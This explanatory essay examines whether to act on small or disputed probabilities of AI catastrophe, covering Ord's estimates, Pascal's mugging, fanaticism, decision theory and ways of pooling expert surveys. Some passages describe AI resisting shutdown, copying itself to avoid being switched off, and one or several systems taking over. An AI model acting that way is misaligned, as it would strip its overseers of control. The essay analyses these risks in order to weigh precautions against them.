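# Acting on small or disputed probabilities of AI catastrophe: the philosophers' debate

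## Why might a small chance of AI catastrophe be worth acting on?

People who study advanced AI disagree widely about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Some put the chance far below 1%, while the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. No such catastrophe has happened before, so no forecaster has a track record that could settle the disagreement. Philosophers ask how people and governments should act while it lasts.

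In this debate, a credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving a thousand people has the same expected value as saving ten for certain. By this standard, an action can be worth taking even if it will probably make no difference, such as wearing a seat belt on any particular drive.

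### Ord's estimate

The best-known argument for acting comes from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The largest risk was "unaligned AI", roughly AI whose goals conflict with human ones, at 1 in 10. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

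Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that his 10% figure for AI was the product of two guesses: about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. The 50% started from expert views. An extract from the book, Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), cites a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers, who on average gave a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of them also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as extinction. The 20% was Ord's own judgement. He thought that nobody yet knew how to give a machine the full range of human values, and that a capable system trained to maximise a reward would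 have reason to resist being switched off.

Ord asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from his figures, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low, so his 10% for AI could mean anything from about 3% to 30%. A researcher writing as MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even this range surprisingly precise for such a subject, and thought that uncertainty spanning orders of magnitude might still be appropriate after years of study. MichaelA also could not tell what the 10% covers. If it excludes deliberate misuse of obedient AI systems, or a slow handover of power to machines, Ord's estimate of the total risk from AI would be higher than 10%.

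Precision mattered less to Ord because he thought an existential risk of either 1% or 10% would be a key global priority. The gap between his estimate and that of a more sceptical reader, who puts the risk at 1 in 100, may therefore make little practical difference. It also does not take much evidence to close. By Bayes' rule, a finding eleven times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one would raise an estimate from 1% to 10%.

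Ord has not moved far from the estimate since. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that none of his rounded figures had shifted much and that the picture for AI was mixed. Language models had learned a great deal about human values, and governments had begun to pay attention, but the largest technology companies were now racing one another. In July 2026, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), he gave 2038 as his median date for AI capable of taking over the world, with an 80% interval from roughly three years to more than a century away. That implies better than even odds within a hundred years, so if the 20% were unchanged, the product would now exceed 10%.

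### Counting only people alive today

One can defend the claim that even a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe deserves priority without taking any view about future generations. In a world of 8 billion people, a measure that removes a tenth of a 5% extinction risk lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which saves 40 million lives in expectation. If the risk is 0.1%, the same measure lowers it by a hundredth of a percentage point and saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Two people with these estimates disagree fifty-fold about the benefit, but both have grounds for a large programme, provided the measure works.

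In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) estimated that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million expected lives. His calculation requires a cut of 0.1 percentage points. That is a fiftieth of the risk for someone who puts it at 5%, but all of it for someone who puts it at 0.1%, and no research programme could plausibly eliminate the whole risk. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he did not know how worried to be, and because the stakes were so high.

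Ord made the same calculation in his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. Someone 99% sure that AI will not cause extinction still accepts 80 million deaths in expectation, he said, which is more than the Second World War killed. He also cited the Asilomar principles, a statement on AI whose signatories include Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. He said they call for planning in proportion to the expected harm, and he thought present efforts fell far short of that.

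In these calculations, a catastrophe means that everyone dies. Ord's 10% also includes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control, so a count of lives should use only the probability that everyone dies.

Carl Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, turned the present-people version into an argument about public spending. They used Ord's figures for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, which is about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expected the world population to stay under 9 billion. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within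 ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They acknowledge that spreading the risk evenly is a simplification, because the danger from AI may lie mostly in later decades.

The next step uses a method that governments already apply to road safety and pollution. Officials estimate what citizens would pay for a small cut in their own chance of dying, and compare the total with the programme's cost. Suppose a government values each expected death averted at $10 million, and a programme lowers the risk for each of 340 million residents by 1 in 10,000. The programme averts 34,000 expected deaths, so it passes the test if it costs less than $340 billion.

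This argument works only if the risk exceeds some fairly low value and something affordable can reduce it. Shulman and Thornley stress that their estimates need not be accurate as long as the threshold is met. With AI, the second premise is probably the weaker one. Nobody can observe how much a given safety measure lowers the chance of an event that has never happened, and a measure that doesn't lower it at all saves no lives in expectation, however high the risk.

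### Counting future generations

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, and its strong form holds that they are the main one. On this view, human extinction would be far worse than the deaths alone, because it would also prevent future generations from existing.

Nick Bostrom gave the most quoted version of this calculation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then be worth at least 100 million expected lives. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same reduction is worth 80 expected lives.

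To get from 80 to 100 million, one must also believe that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed, that humanity will have a long and mostly good future if it survives the present danger, and that expected value is still the right guide when probabilities are minute. Critics who reject the last premise call the result fanaticism, the thesis that any chance, however tiny, can outweigh a sure good if the stakes are high enough.

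Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but advise against basing public policy on it. They argue that many people reject its premise about future people, and that governments that accepted it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not tolerate. Shulman and Thornley would prefer longtermists to campaign for policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The two approaches differ over projects such as refuges built to help civilisation recover, which offer little to people alive now but a great deal to their possible descendants.

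### An estimate with no steps to check

Both versions need a probability, and Ord's is hard to examine. He wrote in *The Precipice* that his figures do not simply summarise the arguments in its chapters, because he knows more about the risks than he could fit into a few pages. A reader who doubts the 20% therefore has no particular step to dispute. The survey behind the 50% is also weak evidence. Ord recorded in a footnote that the date for even odds was 2061 when respondents were asked about all tasks, but 2138 when some were asked about all occupations instead. Being skilled at building AI systems also may not make someone skilled at forecasting technology.

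A sceptic can spell out the missing steps: human-level AI has to arrive this century, gain the power to displace humanity, have a reason to do so, and stay dominant permanently. If the first step has a 50% chance and each later step 10%, the overall probability is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is two hundred times lower than Ord's figure.

Writing out the steps makes an estimate easier to criticise, but it does not make it accurate. Each 10% has to be the chance of that step given all the steps before it. Once an AI has both the power and the motive to push humanity aside, a 90% chance that its dominance would be temporary seems optimistic. If permanence is nearly certain, the estimate rises tenfold, to 0.5%. The steps also describe only one system acting alone, which leaves out a takeover by many systems that coordinate. Ord conceded that the case was speculative, but argued in the extract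 printed in Nautilus that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a very small one, such as an asteroid strike.

Even at the sceptic's estimate of 0.05%, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk would save an expected 400,000 people now living, so the low estimate also weakens the case for acting less than it first appears to. The sceptic's case is stronger against Ord's further claim, which gives *The Precipice* its title, that humanity is passing through a period of danger so great that it must be short.

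### If the danger never passes

That further claim matters because the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a high level of existential risk, which he grants, makes reducing that risk less valuable to a longtermist.

In his simplest model, every century of human survival has the same value, v, and the same risk of catastrophe, r. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r, or six centuries' worth if the risk is 1 in 6. Suppose a measure removes a fraction f of this century's risk and doesn't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, so the gain is f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Removing a tenth of the risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 600, and removing all of it is worth one century. Ten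 more years of human civilisation is a great deal by ordinary standards, but far less than the astronomical values in Bostrom's calculation. The argument doesn't affect the present-people version.

Longtermists reply that the risk will not stay the same. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has grown powerful faster than it has grown wise, and Ord's "precipice" is the same idea. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have only about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that such a period must therefore be short, because humanity will either fail or bring the risk down. If humanity survived and faced only natural dangers, which Ord puts at no more than about 1 in 10,000 per century, it could expect to last some 10,000 centuries. Removing a tenth of today's 1-in-6 risk would then be worth about 167 centuries.

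The gain depends on how far the risk falls. If it settles at 1% per century, the same measure gains less than two centuries. Ord's reasoning shows that a period of very high risk has to end, but it could end in catastrophe. His reasoning is also weaker when the estimated risk is lower. Ord accepted in the same interview that if the risk were only 1%, the dangerous period could perhaps go on for a very long time, and at the sceptic's 1 in 2,000 there would be little to force it to end. A longtermist who thinks the risk is small therefore needs some other reason to expect lasting safety. Ord looks to norms, treaties and institutions that would keep existential risk low for good, and thinks that decades of work could bring substantial progress. Longtermists can work towards this, but under Thorstad's model they also need evidence that humanity is likely to achieve it.

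## Is acting on such a risk a case of Pascal's mugging?

A longtermist without that evidence can still argue that even a slim chance of a vast future has great expected value. Critics reply that a stranger with a good enough story could use the same reasoning to rob people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this point in 2007 with a thought experiment he named Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if the victim refuses. The victim is almost sure the stranger is lying, but the stranger can always name a larger number. Unless the victim's doubt grows as fast as the number, the expected deaths will eventually outweigh five dollars. Bostrom retold the story in 2009 as a dialogue in which Blaise Pascal hands over his wallet for the promise of an astronomical reward.

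The philosopher Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaced the magic with research on existential risk. A stranger in a pub gives Pascal's descendant some papers by Bostrom, Ord and others, which estimate that 10^16 people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. The stranger says that a secret organisation is preparing a deadly plague, and that the brewery that makes the pub's ale also develops vaccines but will lose its electricity unless someone buys one more pint. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. That still leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (the dialogue gives 200, apparently a slip), and Pascal buys the pint.

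The mugger then points out that every action has some chance of destroying humanity. On the way to one grocery shop, Pascal might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that he can invent an equally silly story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might make some future leader more impulsive, so the two risks cancel out. But they are very unlikely to cancel exactly. With so many lives at stake, the slightest difference in risk outweighs everything else Pascal cares about, so he has to choose a shop by guessing which is less likely to end the world.

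Pascal is vulnerable because he accepts fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines this as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value must agree, since any V greater than v/ε is large enough. Wilkinson's example is a choice between giving $2,000 to a charity that will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria and giving it to one that studies whether an exotic form of matter could run blissful minds in the far future. The gift's chance of making the research succeed might be 1 in 10^100, but a fanatic would still fund it if success would create enough of these minds.

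### The size of the risk and the chance of making a difference

People who worry about AI often reply that a risk of 1% or 5% is not tiny. People routinely guard against much smaller risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance that a failure causes a fatal crash on any given flight is below one in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Inspectors check buildings whose chance of collapsing in a given year is perhaps one in a million. Astronomers look for asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide, which hit Earth only about once in 150 million years. Most people consider these precautions prudent, and a 1% chance of catastrophe is ten thousand times greater than a one-in-a-million chance.

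Elliott Thornley, Shulman's co-author, thinks this reply misses the point. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to rig the toss for heaven in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that handing over your wallet makes any difference is minute, so you should keep it. For Thornley, whether an action is a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that it changes the outcome, however likely the bad outcome is.

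The aviation example largely holds after this correction. One pilot skipping one briefing raises the chance of a crash by far less than one in a million, but the briefing is still worth doing, because it takes little effort and investigators know from past accidents how such precautions work. Pascal has no comparable evidence about the pint.

For AI, the correction matters more to individuals than to governments. A government that lowers the risk by half a percentage point has a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a catastrophe and saves 40 million present lives in expectation, so its case is not a Pascal's mugging. A donor whose $3,500 lowers the risk by one in a trillion saves only 0.008 lives in expectation if we count just the 8 billion people now alive. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) cites an estimate that the best health charities save a life for about $3,500, so the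 donor would do about 125 times as much good by giving to them. But if humanity could live on Earth for another billion years, with 10 billion people in each century, 10^17 future lives are at stake and the gift saves 100,000 of them in expectation. The donor's case for reducing AI risk depends entirely on future people and a one-in-a-trillion chance, so the charge of mugging has some force.

One answer is that small contributions add up. Five billion such gifts would together lower the risk by half a percentage point, so anyone who dismisses each gift as too small to matter must also dismiss the 40 million lives they save together. This shows that each gift is worth its share of the total benefit, but not that the total benefit justifies the money spent. Thornley himself answers that individuals have much better odds than the mugging comparison implies. He thinks most of his readers are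 at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

### Why fanaticism is hard to reject

A donor who has only the one-in-a-trillion chance might say that fanaticism is absurd. Wilkinson agrees that this objection has force but doubts that we should put much trust in intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

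Wilkinson also argues that a chain of small, attractive trade-offs leads to fanaticism. In Beckstead and Thomas's version (*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, 2023), God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by only a tenth of one per cent, so refusing seems too cautious. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket that would give 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

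Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, ranks some such long shot above the certain year. Under a timid theory, there is a point at which no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Few philosophers want to give up transitivity, so most of the argument is about whether timidity is any better than recklessness.

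Surprisingly, a timid theory can reject the result of a series of changes that each seem worthwhile. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of producing a winner, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Now suppose a win instead saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise, which looks like a clear improvement. Each later round of changes multiplies the larger number of lives by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 rounds in all, a win saves 10^1003 lives 99% of the time and nobody otherwise. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%, and a timid theory can imply that no prize justifies such a fall.

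Wilkinson's Egyptology Objection, adapted from Derek Parfit, is that a timid theory can make a decision depend on people it cannot affect. The simplest timid theory sets a ceiling on total value, so that each extra life adds less as the world approaches the ceiling. How close the world already is depends on everyone who has ever lived, so a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets might need to know how many people lived well in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas construct a case in which lives in another galaxy have the same effect, and a timid theory therefore fails to favour creating a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may know how they would rank two gambles whatever they learned about the past, yet be unable to rank them that way now.

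Jacob Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, answers that some of these arguments damage only the less plausible moderate theories, and that others raise problems for fanatics too. The Egyptology Objection is hard to use against someone who maximises expected value and adds up lives one by one, because the Egyptians then add the same amount to every option and don't affect the comparison. But fanatics do have serious trouble with infinite gambles, a problem Tarsney emphasises.

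### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat small enough probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. With a threshold of one in a billion, Pascal could ignore the story about the pint.

Beckstead and Thomas object that the results depend on how one describes the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above the threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below it. Someone who listed them separately would ignore them all. Small risks also accumulate. If crossing a road without looking carries an 8-in-a-million chance of injury, a pedestrian with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 could ignore the risk once a day for fifty years, by which time the chance of at least one injury would be about 14%.

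Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It sets aside the very best and very worst outcomes, up to some small total probability, and uses them only to break ties. How the outcomes are described then makes no difference. But Tarsney's analysis shows that tail discounting does little to help the reluctant donor. If the donor puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5%, the catastrophe is not in the tail. The donor's effect on that probability is tiny, but tail discounting gives it about as much weight as ordinary expected value does. The donor could instead ignore the unlikely circumstances in which the gift proves decisive, but the answer would then depend on how finely the donor divides up the circumstances.

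Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* bases the threshold on evidence. Evidence is often too coarse to give a very improbable outcome a definite probability, and this is sometimes a good reason to round down to zero. The donor probably can't tell a one-in-a-trillion effect from one a thousand times smaller. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the rate of asteroid strikes from craters and observations, so they would not have this reason to ignore the risk.

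### Tarsney's middle position

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney rejects both fanaticism and its opposite. His case against fanaticism uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is 2 if tails comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. An expected-value maximiser therefore prefers playing the game to receiving any prize it could yield, and Tarsney shows that any fanatic would have the same preference in a game with suitable prizes.

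The fanatic must now choose between ticket A and ticket B, where A pays more than B however the coin lands. Anyone who takes A may, after seeing the prize, exchange it for a fresh ticket C, which is slightly worse than B. The fanatic can foresee making that exchange whatever A pays, and so chooses B to avoid ending up with C. But B is certain to pay less than A would have if kept. A fanatic could reply that nobody should expect to plan perfectly when the possibilities are infinite. Tarsney would consider this reply if he found the arguments for fanaticism convincing.

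The argument he takes most seriously starts from the idea that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances. Imagine a thousand groups of possible people. In one arrangement, exactly one group will exist, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that group. In the other, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the groups will exist, and otherwise none will. Each person has the same chance of existing in both arrangements, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a thousand groups is as good as one group for certain. With more groups, the same reasoning works for a chance as small as you like.

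Tarsney answers with a story in which a black hole will destroy Earth in fifty years and humanity can build only one of two escape ships. Each ship will work only if a different theory of physics is true, and the two theories are equally likely. One theory implies that the universe contains millions of other civilisations, and the other that humanity is probably alone. Each person's chance of survival is the same with either ship, but Tarsney thinks it reasonable to build the one that works if humanity is probably alone, because intelligent life would then very probably survive somewhere. If he is right, it is reasonable to care about the chance of an acceptable overall outcome, and to refuse a long shot for that reason.

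Anti-fanaticism is the view that one should prefer a large enough sure benefit to a small enough chance of a better outcome, however high the stakes. Tarsney argues that the view must also cover small changes in probability, because nobody working on existential risk is choosing between certain doom and a slim hope. This broader view leads to a circle of supposed improvements. Suppose someone always prefers a sure extra year of happy life to any one-in-a-million shift in probability. They face a million equally likely futures, each with at least a million happy years. They must consider it an improvement to add a year to every future and take a million years from one, since the loss has only a one-in-a-million chance of mattering. But if this is repeated until each future has had its turn to lose a million years, every future has also gained a million years, and nothing has changed.

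Tarsney calls his view Constrained Permissivism. On this view, a rational person may put an upper limit on how much any outcome counts, and so turn down some long shots however large the prize. They may also have no settled preference between a long shot and a sure thing, as long as their plans don't leave them with something clearly worse than they could have had. The view treats both unlimited fanaticism and the circular kind of anti-fanaticism as irrational. It still permits a wide range of preferences, because the limit can be high enough to make no difference in any realistic case. Even a low limit doesn't always favour the sure thing. If extinction is unlikely and the future will probably be excellent, saving one more life adds almost nothing to a world already near the limit, and a tiny cut in extinction risk may be worth more.

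### How uncertainty about the rest of the world changes the choice

Tarsney argues that much of this freedom disappears in practice. The argument, first developed in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), relies only on stochastic dominance, a principle that most decision theorists accept. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Under the principle, a rational person should choose the dominant option over the other.

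Considered alone, the donor's long shot doesn't dominate saving one life, because it will almost certainly achieve nothing. But a donor who cares about the total value in the world is also uncertain about the value of everything the gift can't affect, including past people, animals and perhaps distant civilisations. Tarsney compares this with choosing a pension fund when you care about your total wealth at retirement and are also unsure what your other assets will be worth.

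For any target total value, saving one life makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls short of the target by less than the value of one life. The long shot rarely succeeds, but when it does, it can make up an enormous shortfall. If the background value is uncertain enough, and extreme values are not too improbable, the long shot can offer the better chance of reaching the target, whatever the target is. When the possible prize is small compared with the spread of background value, this comparison closely follows expected value. Once the prize is much larger than the spread, increasing it further hardly helps. The long shot then dominates only if its chance of success is greater than roughly s/R, where s is the sure benefit and R is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of background value.

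Suppose R is worth 100 trillion human lives. The long shot then beats saving one life for certain only if its chance of success is above 1 in 100 trillion. The donor's chance of one in a trillion is 100 times that threshold if survival guarantees a vast future. If survival has only a 1% chance of leading to one, the relevant probability falls to 1 in 100 trillion, exactly the threshold.

Tarsney's own figures for a $3,500 gift are similarly close. His cautious estimate assumes a 1% extinction risk this century, a tenth of it from biotechnology, and a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the biotechnology risk. His optimistic estimate assumes that $100 billion lowers extinction risk by a full percentage point. After allowing for a 1% chance that survival leads to a vast future, the estimates give probabilities of about 1 in 700 trillion and 1 in 300 billion, on either side of the line.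 Tarsney thinks the long shot is probably the better choice, because even a 1% credence in the optimistic estimate would be enough.

Neither estimate is specific to AI, and the conclusion depends heavily on R. Much of the uncertainty comes from past animals. If only past humans counted and R were a few billion lives, both estimates would fall far short. The argument also assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the value of everyone's lives, which many people reject. For those who accept it, the ancient Egyptians do matter, because uncertainty about their lives is part of what makes the long shot reasonable.

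Dominance doesn't require everything that expected value does. Any of us could conceivably be carrying a new pathogen that will wipe out humanity. With enough future lives at stake, an expected-value maximiser might have to wear full protective equipment to work every day. Tarsney thinks a rational person may decline to do so, because the reduction in risk is too small to justify the burden.

### What to establish before acting

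Tarsney's argument still needs credible probabilities. He thinks it would be overconfident to give the "time of perils" hypothesis a probability below 0.1%. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad objects to assigning substantial probabilities to disputed claims in this way without offering much new evidence for them.

The physicist Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, sets three conditions for taking such calculations seriously: a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a survey of other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is at least as large. The lower bound keeps a mere possibility from counting as evidence. The upper bound stops a mugger from overcoming every doubt by naming a bigger number. The survey deals with Pascal's two grocery shops, each with its own story of disaster.

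Kent does not use these conditions to dismiss small risks. In 2000 he criticised physicists' assurances that collider experiments were safe. One of their bounds put the chance of accidentally destroying Earth at no more than 2 in 100,000. He pointed out that this still allowed about 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive. He now wants more research into physics beyond quantum theory, partly because it might make AI far more powerful. He admits that he cannot definitively answer his own questions about that proposal.

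A government could meet Kent's first condition with rough figures. Even if its programme were a hundred times less effective than officials believed, it would still save 400,000 present lives in expectation. The donor needs a lower bound on an effect of one in a trillion, and must also show that the gift won't raise the risk instead, for example by helping a company build more dangerous systems sooner.

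## How should experts' conflicting probabilities be combined?

Even a government with an effective programme has to decide whose risk estimate to use, because removing a given share of the risk brings more benefit when the risk is larger.

### What the experts estimate

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year, about 15% of those they contacted. Of the 2,778, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence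 at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Another 661 respondents estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the outcome from any cause. One route to a disaster can't be more likely than the disaster itself, so the wording probably affected the answers. The group ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists those results as still to come.

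The Forecasting Research Institute compared experts with superforecasters, people who have predicted political and economic events unusually well over short periods. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 participants argued in teams and revised their forecasts. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for distant dates the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports median estimates of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Both groups still gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk.

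The institute then investigated why the two sides had not converged. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks on reading and discussion. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group started from the thought that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to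 extinction.

The participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and might bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would discover AI systems that could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2.

Two newer surveys cover smaller disasters. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel estimated in May and June 2026 the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2100 if AI advances rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it advances slowly. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave 12% for a similar event. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts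 in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk, and let them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, though a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction.

### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers have asked how far people should change their minds when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as good at judging the question as they are. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each friend should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely.

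Adam Elga defends the same conclusion, known as the equal-weight view, with an argument about track records. If you side with yourself whenever you and a peer disagree, you will conclude each time that the peer made the mistake, and eventually that you are the better judge, without ever checking who was right.

Thomas Kelly, who defends a steadfast view, replies that the original evidence still counts. Suppose the evidence about AI really supports a risk of 1%, and one expert reads it correctly while an equally able colleague arrives at 25%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to the middle, although only one of them has made a mistake. Kelly thinks the first expert may stay much closer to 1%, because the evidence supports that figure. In later work he accepts that a peer's opinion is itself some evidence. His view is hard to apply to AI because the colleague feels just as sure of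 having read the evidence correctly, and the two can't settle the matter by rechecking the arithmetic, as diners who disagree about a bill can.

The equal-weight view may not apply to the sceptics and the concerned experts either. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither has much reason to regard the other as a peer on it. The same could be true of these two groups, who disagreed about how fast the world changes and how far to trust theory. A concerned expert might also cite *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried.

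Anyone who does want to give both groups equal weight has to choose how to average their estimates. Averaging the probabilities 0.12% and 20% gives about 10%, but multiplying their odds, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability gives 1.7%.

### Three pooling rules

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability to odds by dividing it by the probability that the event won't happen, so 10% becomes 1/9. It then multiplies the n people's odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. The median is the middle estimate.

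Suppose six experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, two at 10% and two at 50%. The arithmetic mean is 12.6% and the median is 1%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1/99 for six experts, 1/9 for two and 1 for two. The tenth root of their product is about 0.041, which corresponds to a probability of 3.9%. If the six sceptics lower their estimates to 0.001% and the other four keep theirs, the arithmetic mean falls only to 12.0%, but the median falls to 0.001% and the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 0.06%.

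| Pooling rule | Six sceptics at 1% | Six sceptics at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 0.001% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.9% | 0.06% |
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | 12.0% |

The choice of rule can determine whether a government adopts a policy. A precaution that costs $10 billion and removes a fifth of the risk of a $1 trillion loss breaks even when the risk is 5%. With the original estimates, it is worth about $25 billion by the arithmetic mean, $8 billion by the geometric mean and $2 billion by the median. A government that uses the arithmetic mean will therefore buy it, and one that uses either of the other rules won't. Using the median amounts to a majority vote, so the six experts with estimates below 5% outvote the other four, however high those four estimates are.

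The same choice arises with real surveys. If a precaution is worth taking only when the probability of catastrophe is above 10%, the mean answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues would justify it, but the median would not.

### The case for the geometric mean

Supporters of the geometric mean object that the arithmetic mean ignores information in very low estimates. In the example, six experts lower their estimates a thousandfold and the arithmetic mean hardly moves. If those experts have found a serious flaw in the argument for catastrophe, the pooled figure ought to fall by more.

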